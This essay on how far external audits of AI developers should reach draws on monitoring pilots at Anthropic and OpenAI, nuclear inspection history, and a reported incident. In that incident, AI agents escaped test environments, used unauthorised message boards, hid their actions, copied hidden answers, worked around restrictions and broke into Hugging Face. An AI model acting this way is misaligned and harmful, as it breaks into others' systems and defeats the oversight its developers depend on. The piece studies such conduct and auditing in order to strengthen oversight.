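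The evidence for this comes mainly from two pilots in which evaluators worked inside a company to test its monitoring of its own AI agents. Neither pilot was an investigation of an incident. In the first, METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026, which METR (2026) described that March and in more detail in May. METR's evaluator, David Rein, had substantial access to the relevant systems and could ask Anthropic's staff questions. He wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some of his colleagues at METR received a redacted version.

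Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses Rein found. He thought many weaknesses of this kind were easy to guess, but many others were very hard to spot without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. So the pilot only partly supports the second premise, because a competent outsider with a rough description of the system might have found some of the weaknesses.

A small test that Rein gave Anthropic's models provides stronger evidence. He asked them to distinguish 16 good ideas for getting around the company's controls from 16 bad ones. The best model got 59% right, when guessing would give 50%. A human specialist in monitoring got about 90% on a sample of 12. METR concluded that the models knew very little about how Anthropic's safeguards worked and that this greatly limited what they could do against them. Rein added that a substantial part of his confidence in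 the monitoring depended on the models' ignorance. The danger from those models therefore depended on what they could see in Anthropic's systems, such as internal documents or code. An outsider who built a mock-up of those systems would have to guess what the models could see, and a wrong guess could make her results far too reassuring.

The second pilot took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to find out how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could disable or evade the monitoring. Both organisations were also involved in the Hugging Face investigation, which was separate but overlapped with the pilot. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to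 some technical staff, but that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site. They worked on company devices that never left the building.

METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. It also estimated how much of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, which no test of a model could have shown. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives the estimate as 75% to 94%. Eligibility is a modest standard, because a monitor can still miss harm in the traffic it scans. The width of the range suggests that even people with deep access found it hard to measure how much the monitoring covered.

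The public can check very little of this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose what the company had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

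Working inside a company doesn't fully solve the problem of changing systems either. The pilot at OpenAI assessed the monitoring as it stood up to 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while the researchers were there. Developers can't always recreate their own conditions. To check new safeguards for its long-running model, OpenAI replayed some sessions where the model had misbehaved. It conceded that the model might not misbehave in the same way again, because of randomness and because the environment was imperfectly reconstructed. This supports the second premise, since a company that can't reliably rebuild its own test environment is unlikely to build a faithful copy for anyone else.

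But the second premise is much more about access than scope. It shows that an auditor should examine a system where it runs. She could do that with a narrow scope, for example if the developer let her test the disputed agent on its live servers but didn't let her ask about anything else. The second premise supports a wider scope only when combined with the first.

### Who decides what the auditor looks for

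The Hugging Face investigation is the best available test of the third premise, because METR had set out what such an investigation should cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Investigators would find out which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents reasoned. They would also ask whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes.

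The agreed scope was much smaller. The table compares it with what OpenAI covered in its own publications.

| Question | Outside investigators | OpenAI's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and on what instructions? | Yes | Yes |
| How did the agents reason, cooperate and hide their actions? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the design of the test contribute? | Yes, at OpenAI's request | Yes |
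| What had agents done during training in May? | No | Yes |
| What did they do in OpenAI's own systems after 13 July? | No | Yes |
| Why did the safeguards fail? | No | Yes |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | No | In part |
| Did staff respond properly to early warnings? | No | In part; the company is still reviewing this |
| Will the planned remedies work? | No | It describes them and expects them to help |

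The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for answers to the last six questions. These include nearly all the questions about the company's own conduct, as opposed to that of its agents.

OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. The parties settled the terms on 29 July. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they started work a week before OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, about the incident. In that talk, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. So when the investigators accepted the dates, the public didn't yet know one of the best reasons to look further back. It is unclear how much the investigators knew.

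OpenAI's seventh question, whether the test had contributed, could be an example of steering or of the opposite. It extended the investigation from the agents to part of their surroundings, which led to one of the most useful findings. But the answer also drew attention to broken tasks in a published benchmark, while the company's monitoring and its response to alerts stayed out of scope.

The selection of evidence also affected what the investigators learned. For the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. Redwood Research and METR say they understood substantially more after each return visit and significantly revised the report. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, they would have published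 a less complete and less accurate report, even though nobody had tried to mislead them.

A commenter on the report's LessWrong page was harsher, blaming OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, and suggested legislation for the most serious incidents. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's November agreements with assessors, some of which let the company choose which staff the assessors speak to.

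None of this shows that OpenAI steered the investigators away from a fault. On the day they published, OpenAI disclosed that its monitors hadn't been running and that its staff had let a suspicious run continue, both of which are more embarrassing than most of what the investigators found. It also chose to invite them back. The narrow scope has an innocent explanation too, since a full investigation could take weeks or months and METR itself had said that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. But the premise is only that a narrow scope makes steering possible. The investigation supports this, because the investigators' report couldn't have corrected OpenAI if it had kept quiet about its monitors.

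But a wide scope can also make an auditor dependent on the company. The three investigators had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators caught a number of errors, suspected that the model described the agents' conduct too charitably, and couldn't rule out that it had sometimes deceived them. If the same three people had also examined the safeguards, the training runs and the company's response in the same six days, they would have depended even more on the model and on what OpenAI's staff told them was important.

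So the third premise is about who sets the scope. An auditor with a narrow scope that she chose herself is harder to steer than one with a wide scope and a guide from the company. A wider scope helps if it gives her more places to look when an explanation doesn't satisfy her, but much less if she has no time to look there.

Another form of influence would remain however the scope was defined. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The same pressure probably applies to any auditor who needs the company's permission to come back.

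### Before the final checkpoint

The fourth premise fits the Hugging Face case well. The model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule requiring auditors to test each model before release would not have covered it.

OpenAI's timeline of the behaviour starts on 8 May, when an agent in a training run got a task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. Four days later, another agent with a similar problem left a note asking others for a missing file, and by 26 May agents were reaching the internet. The research agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the earlier one was available. OpenAI also found a training task that rewarded an agent for copying the hidden answer, which reinforced the behaviour.

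Unauthorised communication and probing of the test environment's limits both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI says that this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in July. The company is right to be cautious about the cause, since two things can rise together during training without one leading to the other. But an auditor with access only to the finished model might have found that it cheated and still couldn't have formed this hypothesis, because she wouldn't have known that similar behaviour had increased during training.

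Final tests also miss what happens during internal use. OpenAI's long-running model had been through the company's existing evaluations, but during limited use by staff it sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures observed, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group. The company explained that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

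In that account, published on 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since it had restored access several weeks earlier. The same day, its security staff found evidence that its agents had probably been involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. Both can be true because OpenAI's statement concerned the monitored use of one model by staff, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in unmonitored tests. But a reader who took the statement to describe how OpenAI's internal models were behaving that month would have been badly misled. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

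METR's routine assessments of whole companies, announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), already cover models in internal use. In the first assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could examine a model and read its raw reasoning even if the model wasn't approaching release.

OpenAI's experience also provides the best argument against the premise. The company still calls tests before deployment "essential", and it found that when a model improved on tests the company had built from real failures, the model also behaved more safely in use. This suggests that tests of the final version can improve. If they become good enough, what the model did halfway through training may not matter much to a customer, since someone who complains about a coding agent, for example, wants to know what it does now.

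This seems right for harm that a product does after release, provided the tests have caught up. It doesn't help with harm before release, which is the kind suffered by everyone whose systems these models broke into in 2026. The new tests also depended on somebody having watched the model in use, so an auditor judging a developer's tests would still have to ask what the developer's staff had seen.

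This premise supports access to earlier checkpoints, training records and models that the company uses only internally. Like the second premise, it does not support an audit of everything, because an auditor could have all of that access and still know nothing about the company's suppliers or its plans for responding to an alert.

### From four premises to a wider scope

For two reasons, the four premises don't establish that an auditor who starts with one disputed system should examine everything around it, even if all four are true.

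The incidents are a selected sample. Every one of the break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta began with an agent getting out of a test environment, which can't happen unless the environment has a gap. The infrastructure therefore contributed almost by definition. If a chatbot gives wrong answers about drug doses, the cause could easily be in the model alone, and someone who collected many such cases could conclude that infrastructure hardly matters.

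The known incidents are only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. Hugging Face reported its break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI had any evidence that its own agents were involved. If the victim had been less alert, the incident might have taken much longer to come out. Faults in monitoring are especially likely to be missing from the record, because a company with poor monitors notices fewer incidents. The known incidents could therefore be biased in either direction, and nobody can correct for the bias without knowing about the missing cases.

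The pilots are somewhat better evidence, because no incident determined what the evaluators looked at. The evaluators found new weaknesses both times. But the companies had volunteered, and a skilled person who spends three weeks attacking complicated software will usually find something, so the severity of the weaknesses matters more than their existence. At Anthropic, the inspection showed that several details in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models were wrong, but METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the report's main claims. There is no comparable public judgement about OpenAI.

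The second reason is that an investigator can start from the disputed system and follow causes outward, as the Hugging Face investigators more or less did. Nearly all their questions were about the agents' behaviour, yet they found the impossible tasks and the shared package service, neither of which is part of a model, without needing permission to examine the whole company.

The investigators could follow the evidence only within a scope agreed before the work began. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain why they did so without permission. The investigators recorded the remark but noted that they couldn't pursue it, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope. OpenAI later wrote that it believed the unauthorised communication did originate in that training.

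The evidence favours giving a for-cause auditor the right to follow causes wherever they lead, rather than a duty to examine everything from the start. An auditor with that right could have gone from the agents to the training runs, and from the June alert to the people who decided to let the run continue. She would have needed more than six days, but she could have skipped the parts of OpenAI unrelated to the incident.

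An investigation that traces the causes of an incident will not find faults that played no part in it. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found around OpenAI's coding agents probably played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents that carried it out were running in tests that the company's monitors didn't cover. The natural way to find such faults before they cause harm is a routine audit that starts from the infrastructure. The evidence that this works comes mainly from two pilots, which involved three evaluators in total and covered only monitoring and the security controls around it. The pilots are a good reason to inspect monitoring regularly, but they provide much less evidence on whether a routine audit of the whole company would find enough to justify its cost.

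## The case for confining the audit

Opening another part of a company to an auditor has drawbacks even when nothing is wrong there. The developer reveals more of its secrets, and the auditor writes down more that could later be used in a lawsuit. She has less time for the disputed system, her measurements may become harder to interpret, and readers may be more confident than her work justifies.

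### Trade secrets and security

Developers compete partly through knowledge they keep secret, such as how they train their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator on the premises picks up some of this by accident. She may overhear a conversation or see a system outside her remit, and staff may tell her things informally that they would never put in a document. She may also learn how the engineers improve an agent's performance, and she will keep that knowledge when she leaves, even if her files are deleted.

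Some layers hold more valuable secrets than others. METR sorts the information it handles into four categories, and the most sensitive includes model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. An auditor can do a good deal of testing on a released coding agent without any such information, but she needs the most sensitive kind to examine the training environment.

An auditor can also be a weak point in a developer's security. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) discloses two incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems while a flaw left unpublished evaluation data exposed, including some sensitive model output. METR believes that nobody obtained anything sensitive in either incident, but someone had warned it that the May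 attackers might be looking for access to frontier models. A wider audit would give the evaluator more sensitive material that attackers could steal.

Tests can also go wrong at outside organizations. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had exceeded the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two of its outside testing partners.

But outsiders already examine confidential material in many industries, and Charnock and colleagues propose protections with precedents there:

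- Company devices are computers that the developer owns and manages. The auditor uses nothing else, so she has no copies to take home or lose. In American patent cases, reviewers read the other side's source code on a secured computer, take no copies away, and have each visit logged.
- Escorts stay with the auditor on the premises, and the developer can give her a room away from teams that have nothing to do with the audit. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank, with read-only access to its systems.
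- Access logs show what the auditor has opened. The developer can compare them with the agreed scope, cut off her access quickly, and screen anything she wants to take out of the building.
- Vetting means checking the auditor's background before she starts. In nuclear inspection, states must consent to each individual inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets.
- A cooling-off period stops the auditor from joining a competitor for some time afterwards.

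Bank supervision is a limited precedent for using cooling-off periods to protect secrets. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. That discourages them from going easy on a future employer, but it doesn't stop them from taking one bank's secrets to another. To protect an AI developer's secrets, a cooling-off period would have to cover the developer's competitors, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. They argue that an evaluator under strong enough restrictions could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. This is plausible, although a long ban would make it harder to recruit evaluators.

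Evaluators have their own protections. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) explains that only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its output, and that they use an animal codename for it even among themselves. A month after METR published this, attackers stole the key of a researcher who had no access to sensitive material, so the separation limited the damage.

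Protections can also make an audit worse. An escort who keeps an auditor out of restricted rooms also hears what engineers tell the auditor. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they say to auditors.

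Confidentiality therefore seems a better reason to control how an auditor examines a component than to keep her away from it. An auditor who examines many components under escort may put less at risk than one who examines a few remotely, using a key that someone could steal. The confidentiality objection is strongest for training methods, because an auditor can remember what she learns about them after she leaves.

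### Findings that end up in court

When an auditor records a fault, people suing the developer may be able to get that record. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could discourage developers from volunteering for audits. A developer that invites auditors takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by refusing. Their example is a report that a security consultant wrote for Capital One, an American bank.

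Capital One had a contract with the consultant Mandiant years before its 2019 data breach, so that it could respond quickly to an incident. In July 2019, after confirming the breach, the bank hired a law firm. The bank, the lawyers and Mandiant then agreed that Mandiant would provide the same kind of service but work for the lawyers and report to them. When customers sued and asked for the report, the bank claimed that it was "work product", the American term for documents that a party prepares because of litigation and can usually withhold from its opponent.

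In *In re: Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld an order requiring Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report. The court asked whether litigation had been a real likelihood when Mandiant did the work, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report anyway. Nobody disputed that the bank had expected lawsuits, but its new agreement with Mandiant covered the same services as the old one, and it couldn't show that the lawyers' involvement had changed the result. The bank had also shared the report with its board, regulators, outside auditor and dozens of employees.

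A routine audit would probably fail the second part of this test, because the auditor would have written the same report if nobody had sued. The ruling also makes it riskier for developers to agree terms with evaluators in advance, which Charnock and colleagues recommend partly so that an investigation can start quickly after an incident. Capital One had done much the same, and its earlier contract became evidence against its claim. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, described this conflict for companies that plan ahead, but suggested that simple precautions might let them prepare and still keep an investigation private.

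The court's opinion mentions one possible precaution. After a breach at the retailer Target, one investigation looked into how the breach happened and a separate one was done for the company's lawyers, and another court protected only the second. An AI developer could similarly have its lawyers run a private inquiry alongside the audit, but this would protect the lawyers' work and not the auditor's report. To protect the report, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the auditor warn the developer when someone demands her records and ask the court to keep them confidential. Capital One's opponents received the Mandiant report under a protective order of this kind. Charnock and colleagues also mention a clause that lets the developer withdraw before publication, which would reduce its exposure further. But developers would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad, which is when the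 public most needs to see them.

Confining the audit may not help the developer much in court. Under the general rule that the opinion restates, a party to a lawsuit can obtain any relevant material that isn't privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to the needs of the case. The people suing could usually ask for the monitor's logs whether or not an auditor had read them. In a lawsuit about an incident, the most damaging report is likely to be the one on the incident itself, which a confined audit would still produce.

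The legal risk is mainly a reason for developers not to volunteer for an audit at all. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will have to accept much of this risk, since an audit that could never uncover anything embarrassing would be worthless. It is hard to tell how many companies the risk has deterred, because those that stay away for legal reasons have little reason to say so.

### Too few auditors

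TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR had 20 employees in early 2024. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives a later count of around 35, and in October 2026 CNBC reported fewer than 50 full-time staff. The leading developers employ thousands of people. Between 22 September and 5 November, METR published an evaluation of a new Anthropic model, reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report, and its findings on OpenAI's monitoring.

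METR's funding has grown much faster. In November 2025, it said each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent more than money, even though it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

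Other evaluators are growing too. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a new Washington office and plans to hire later in the year. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz describes, provides for six people to work inside the company for four months. That is a large team for the field, but Apollo is examining only whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

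A wider audit needs more kinds of expertise as well as more hours. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that nobody can audit a role without one. If he is even roughly right, someone who is good at attacking monitors may be little help in auditing the training environment.

However, developers cause part of the shortage themselves, and they are poorly placed to cite that part in arguing for narrow audits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers often share a single access point to a model and quickly reach its usage limits. More staff wouldn't solve that. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' good side because access is voluntary, and he attributed the short testing windows and limited access to this.

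The rest of the shortage may shrink if developers commission more audits. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the example of the TÜV, a German system of safety inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers, and the system has since grown to cover vehicles and medical devices. AI evaluators can't wait that long, but they can divide the work among several organisations, as OpenAI's first four assessors are doing. For the next year or two, though, an auditor who adds a component to an audit will usually have to spend less time on another.

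### How to divide 300 hours

A small model can show when it is a mistake to spread that time. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose there is exactly one fault, either in the disputed system or in one of four adjacent components, and that the four are equally likely to hold it. The auditor has 300 hours. If she spends *h* hours on the component that holds the fault, she finds it with probability 1 − e^(−h/100). She would therefore find it 63% of the time with 100 hours in the right place, and 95% with 300. Each extra hour in that place adds less to her chance of finding the fault than the hour before.

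Let *p* be the probability that the disputed system holds the fault. If the auditor spends *a* hours on the system and *b* hours on each of the other four components, her overall chance of finding the fault is

p(1 − e^(−a/100)) + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−b/100)), where a + 4b = 300.

| Probability that the system holds the fault | All 300 hours on the system | 60 hours on each component | Best division |
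|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 76% | 45% | 76% (about 282 hours on the system, 4.5 on each other component) |
| 0.4 | 38% | 45% | 50% (about 138 hours on the system, 40 on each other component) |

The auditor divides her time best by starting with the system, where the fault is most likely to be. Each hour she searches there without finding it makes it less likely that the fault is there. If the probability that the fault was in the system started at 0.4, then after about 98 fruitless hours the fault is equally likely to be in any of the five places, and she should split the remaining 202 hours evenly among them. If it started at 0.8, she doesn't reach that point for about 277 hours, which leaves only about 23 hours to split.

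The argument from scarcity therefore depends on how sure the auditor is about where the fault lies. Confining the audit to the system beats an even split if the chance that the fault is there exceeds about 47%, but it is the best plan only if that chance exceeds about 83%. An auditor who plans for an 80% chance when the true chance is 40%, or the reverse, loses about ten percentage points.

The case for confining the audit also depends on how much time the auditor has. If the probability that the fault lies in the system is 0.4 and she has only 100 hours, she should spend nearly all of them on the system. With 600 hours, the best division of her time finds the fault 73% of the time, while a confined audit finds it only 40% of the time, hardly better than with 300. So confinement makes more sense while auditors are scarce than it would if there were plenty of them.

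The model leaves out several things that would make a wide audit look worse. For example, an auditor might need 40 hours just to get access to an unfamiliar component and learn how it works. That would use up all the time the best division gives her for that component before she had looked for anything.

Other omissions favour a wider scope. Evidence in one place often points to another, so an auditor who reads the agent's transcripts may learn which server to examine next. The fault may also lie in how two components work together, as when a monitor raises more flags than its reviewers can read.

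The model also leaves out deterrence. Staff who know that nobody will ever inspect the training environment may take less care with it, and even rare inspections could make them more careful without finding anything. The model leaves out concealment too, because it treats the fault's location as fixed. A developer that knew the auditor could examine only the disputed system could hide evidence of a problem elsewhere.

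Deterrence and concealment are reasons to give an auditor a wider scope than she expects to use. She could still plan to spend nearly all her time on the disputed system, as long as the developer couldn't be sure she would.

### Noisier measurements

Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, introduces "a lot more sources of variance". Variance here means differences between results caused by something other than what the evaluator is trying to measure.

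An auditor who tests a model on its own can give it the same task a thousand times and change a single word. Once the model has tools, the result may also depend on which web pages it finds, what permissions it has that day, and whether a server responds slowly. When several agents work together, each reads what the others have written, so a small early difference can change what follows. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case are not 1,200 independent observations, because they were exchanging messages. To learn how often a group like that attacks an outside company, an auditor would have to run the whole group many times.

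Evaluators have trouble even with a single model. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that many tests of whether models secretly misbehave relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. More recently, Transluce varied whom a model believed it was talking to while keeping the task the same. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people they believed worked for AI companies. An embedded auditor using a staff account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

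Removing the variance can also remove the behavior the auditor is looking for. If an agent behaves well in 99 runs and breaks into a server in the hundredth because its usual route was slow, a test with no slow servers will miss the problem. Testing the model alone would give her a more precise answer, but the customer complained about the agent with its tools.

Much of an infrastructure audit also doesn't involve measuring behaviour. An auditor can use records and interviews to find out whether a monitor was running on a certain day, or who read an alert and when, and the answers don't become noisier as she examines more components. There are exceptions, such as METR's wide estimate of how much of OpenAI's internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. But Reuel's point mainly supports testing behaviour in a few well-controlled settings, and is a poor reason to keep an auditor away from logs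 and staff.

### Wide but shallow

An auditor with three weeks could spend a day or two on each layer of a company and find nothing serious. The developer could then truthfully announce that outsiders had audited its whole operation, and many people would find this more reassuring than a clean report on one product.

The 300-hour model shows how wrong they could be. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a fault. If the auditor divides her time evenly and finds nothing, the reader's estimate should fall to about 35%. If she spends all her time on the disputed system and finds nothing, it should fall to about 19%, provided any fault had an 80% chance of being in that system. If that chance was only 40%, the estimate should fall only to 38%, which makes the confined audit slightly less reassuring than the evenly divided one.

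A narrow check can also give false assurance. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test whether the safeguards in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were effective. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that they were. Someone who heard only that AISI had tested GPT-5.5 might have assumed that it had verified the safeguards in the released version.

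An auditor can prevent much of this confusion by reporting what she did in each component and what she couldn't check. Charnock and colleagues want public reports to explain their scope and limitations and to indicate whether any redactions affect the conclusions. Apollo has said its reports on OpenAI will include the questions it couldn't assess. A confined audit needs the same disclosures, because readers can misread a good result for one product as a good result for the whole company.

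More people will see a headline about a company-wide audit than a table of hours at the back of the report, so the auditor should probably describe a component as examined only if she had a reasonable chance of finding a fault there. In the model, the best plan at a probability of 0.8 gives each adjacent component about four and a half hours, which would uncover a fault there only about 4% of the time. By that standard, she should report those components as unexamined, even though they were in scope and she looked at each one.

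## How nuclear inspection came to reach undeclared places

For about twenty years, nuclear inspectors checked what a government showed them but had almost no practical way to look in the building next door, much like an auditor who may examine only the disputed system. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had put parts of a secret weapons programme in such neighbouring buildings, and in 1997 governments agreed on wider rights for inspectors.

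The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. If a state doesn't cooperate, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can report it to the UN Security Council.

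### Counting what a state declares

The original system is a form of bookkeeping. A state gives the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and the design of each facility that holds it. The IAEA divides the facility into "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure what goes in and out. It also chooses "strategic points", where inspectors can check those measurements or install seals and cameras.

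Suppose a zone starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. The books should show 530 kg. If a physical count finds 527 kg, the other 3 kg is "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors try to find out whether the measurements were wrong or somebody took the material. They don't have to see everything to do this. A state can ask for a separate zone around a process that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without studying the process.

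On a routine inspection, inspectors may go only to the strategic points and read the relevant records. The standard agreement also allows "special inspections" elsewhere if the IAEA considers a state's information inadequate, but the IAEA must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. Hirsch (2004) explains in *The IAEA Additional Protocol* that the IAEA had hardly ever used this power before 1991 and hadn't authorised its inspectors to look for secret activities.

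Comprehensive safeguards agreements were always meant to cover undeclared nuclear material as well as declared material. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, point out that the agreements apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, but that in practice IAEA inspectors had access only to what the government had declared.

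### What Iraq hid next door

The places inspectors visited in Iraq included a research reactor at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Center. Iraq built and ran undeclared nuclear installations almost next to the reactor and elsewhere in the country. It experimented with three ways of enriching uranium to weapons grade at Tuwaitha and other sites, and separated small amounts of plutonium at Tuwaitha. None of the three methods had produced weapons-usable uranium by the time of the war. But David Kay, who led inspections for the IAEA, told a US Senate committee that Iraq had been only 12 to 18 months from having enough material for a bomb. Pre-war estimates had put it at least four or five years away.

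Inspectors could have measured everything at the reactor correctly and still missed all this. The undeclared buildings were outside every material balance area, so activity in them need not have produced a discrepancy in the books. The count might have revealed only one part of Iraq's plans, a "crash program" to build a bomb from the reactor's own fuel, because that uranium was on the inventory.

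If the IAEA had inspected a larger area around the reactor, it would have covered the other buildings at Tuwaitha but not the sites elsewhere. Inspectors also needed some reason to be suspicious, and the declarations gave them little to compare with what they saw. The IAEA cites Iraq, along with later events in North Korea, as showing that inspectors must look for undeclared material too.

### The wider rights of 1997

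In May 1997 the Board of Governors approved a model text called the Additional Protocol, which a state may choose to add to its safeguards agreement. According to Kerr and Nikitin, 148 countries had signed a protocol by October 2017, and 129 protocols were in force.

A state that joins has to declare much more. It must provide a map of each site that has a declared facility, and describe every building there and its use. It must also declare its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, and its manufacture of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Hirsch gives the example of the Kalaye Electrical Company, a workshop that Iran admitted in 2003 had been making centrifuge components. Inspectors who only counted uranium might never have found such a workshop.

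The IAEA can then check whether the declaration is complete as well as correct. Its rights depend on the kind of place it wants to visit:

| Place | Permitted reason for the visit | Minimum notice | Can the state offer an alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the site of a declared facility | To make sure there is no undeclared material or activity | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already carrying out certain other inspections there | No |
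| Declared mines, and declared places with certain material outside ordinary safeguards | To make sure there is no undeclared material or activity | 24 hours | No |
| A decommissioned facility | To confirm that it is decommissioned | 24 hours | No |
| A declared place without nuclear material, such as a centrifuge workshop | To resolve a question or inconsistency in the declaration | 24 hours | Yes, if it is unable to give access |
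| Any other place the IAEA names | To take environmental samples that could resolve such a question | 24 hours | Yes, including access to a neighbouring place |

The two-hour rule is a direct response to Tuwaitha. It lets inspectors at a reactor who notice something odd about a nearby building enter it on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. A government might hide a good deal of evidence if it had 24 hours, but it would have trouble moving heavy equipment in two.

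Inspectors' powers also vary by location. At a place the state never declared, they can at first only take environmental samples, such as soil or air, which a laboratory analyses for traces of nuclear activity. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't settle the question. At a mine they can do much more, including measuring material and examining records. Hirsch describes the protocol as an effort to turn inspectors from accountants into detectives, but says it does not let them go anywhere at any time. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, the protocol also does not let one state demand an inspection of another.

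Article 4, reproduced in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, forbids the IAEA to verify declared information "mechanistically or systematically", so it can't check every item in a declaration. It may visit buildings on a site "on a selective basis", but it may visit most places farther out only to resolve a question. The rule limits the burden on states with large nuclear industries, where inspectors would otherwise routinely visit hundreds of workshops and laboratories.

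This gives the IAEA somewhat less assurance, since inspectors might not select the building that contains something undeclared. But the state doesn't know in advance which buildings they will select, so the protocol preserves most of the deterrent value of a wide right of access without requiring the IAEA to use it everywhere. This is close to the arrangement that seemed best for the AI auditor with 300 hours.

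### Who draws the boundary

Inspectors have their strongest rights within a site, so much depends on how a site is defined. The US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), which explains the American version of the protocol article by article, defines a site mainly as "the area delimited by the United States" in the design information for a facility. In other countries' protocols, the inspected state also sets the boundary.

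A state could draw a site's boundary to leave out a building it doesn't want inspected. The protocol partly addresses this. If the IAEA thinks activities outside the boundary might be "functionally related" to those on the site, it can identify the location, and the state must make every reasonable effort to explain what is done there and by whom. If the explanation leaves a question open, the IAEA can ask for access. The protocol therefore uses location to decide where inspectors can go by default, and function to let them ask about places outside the boundary.

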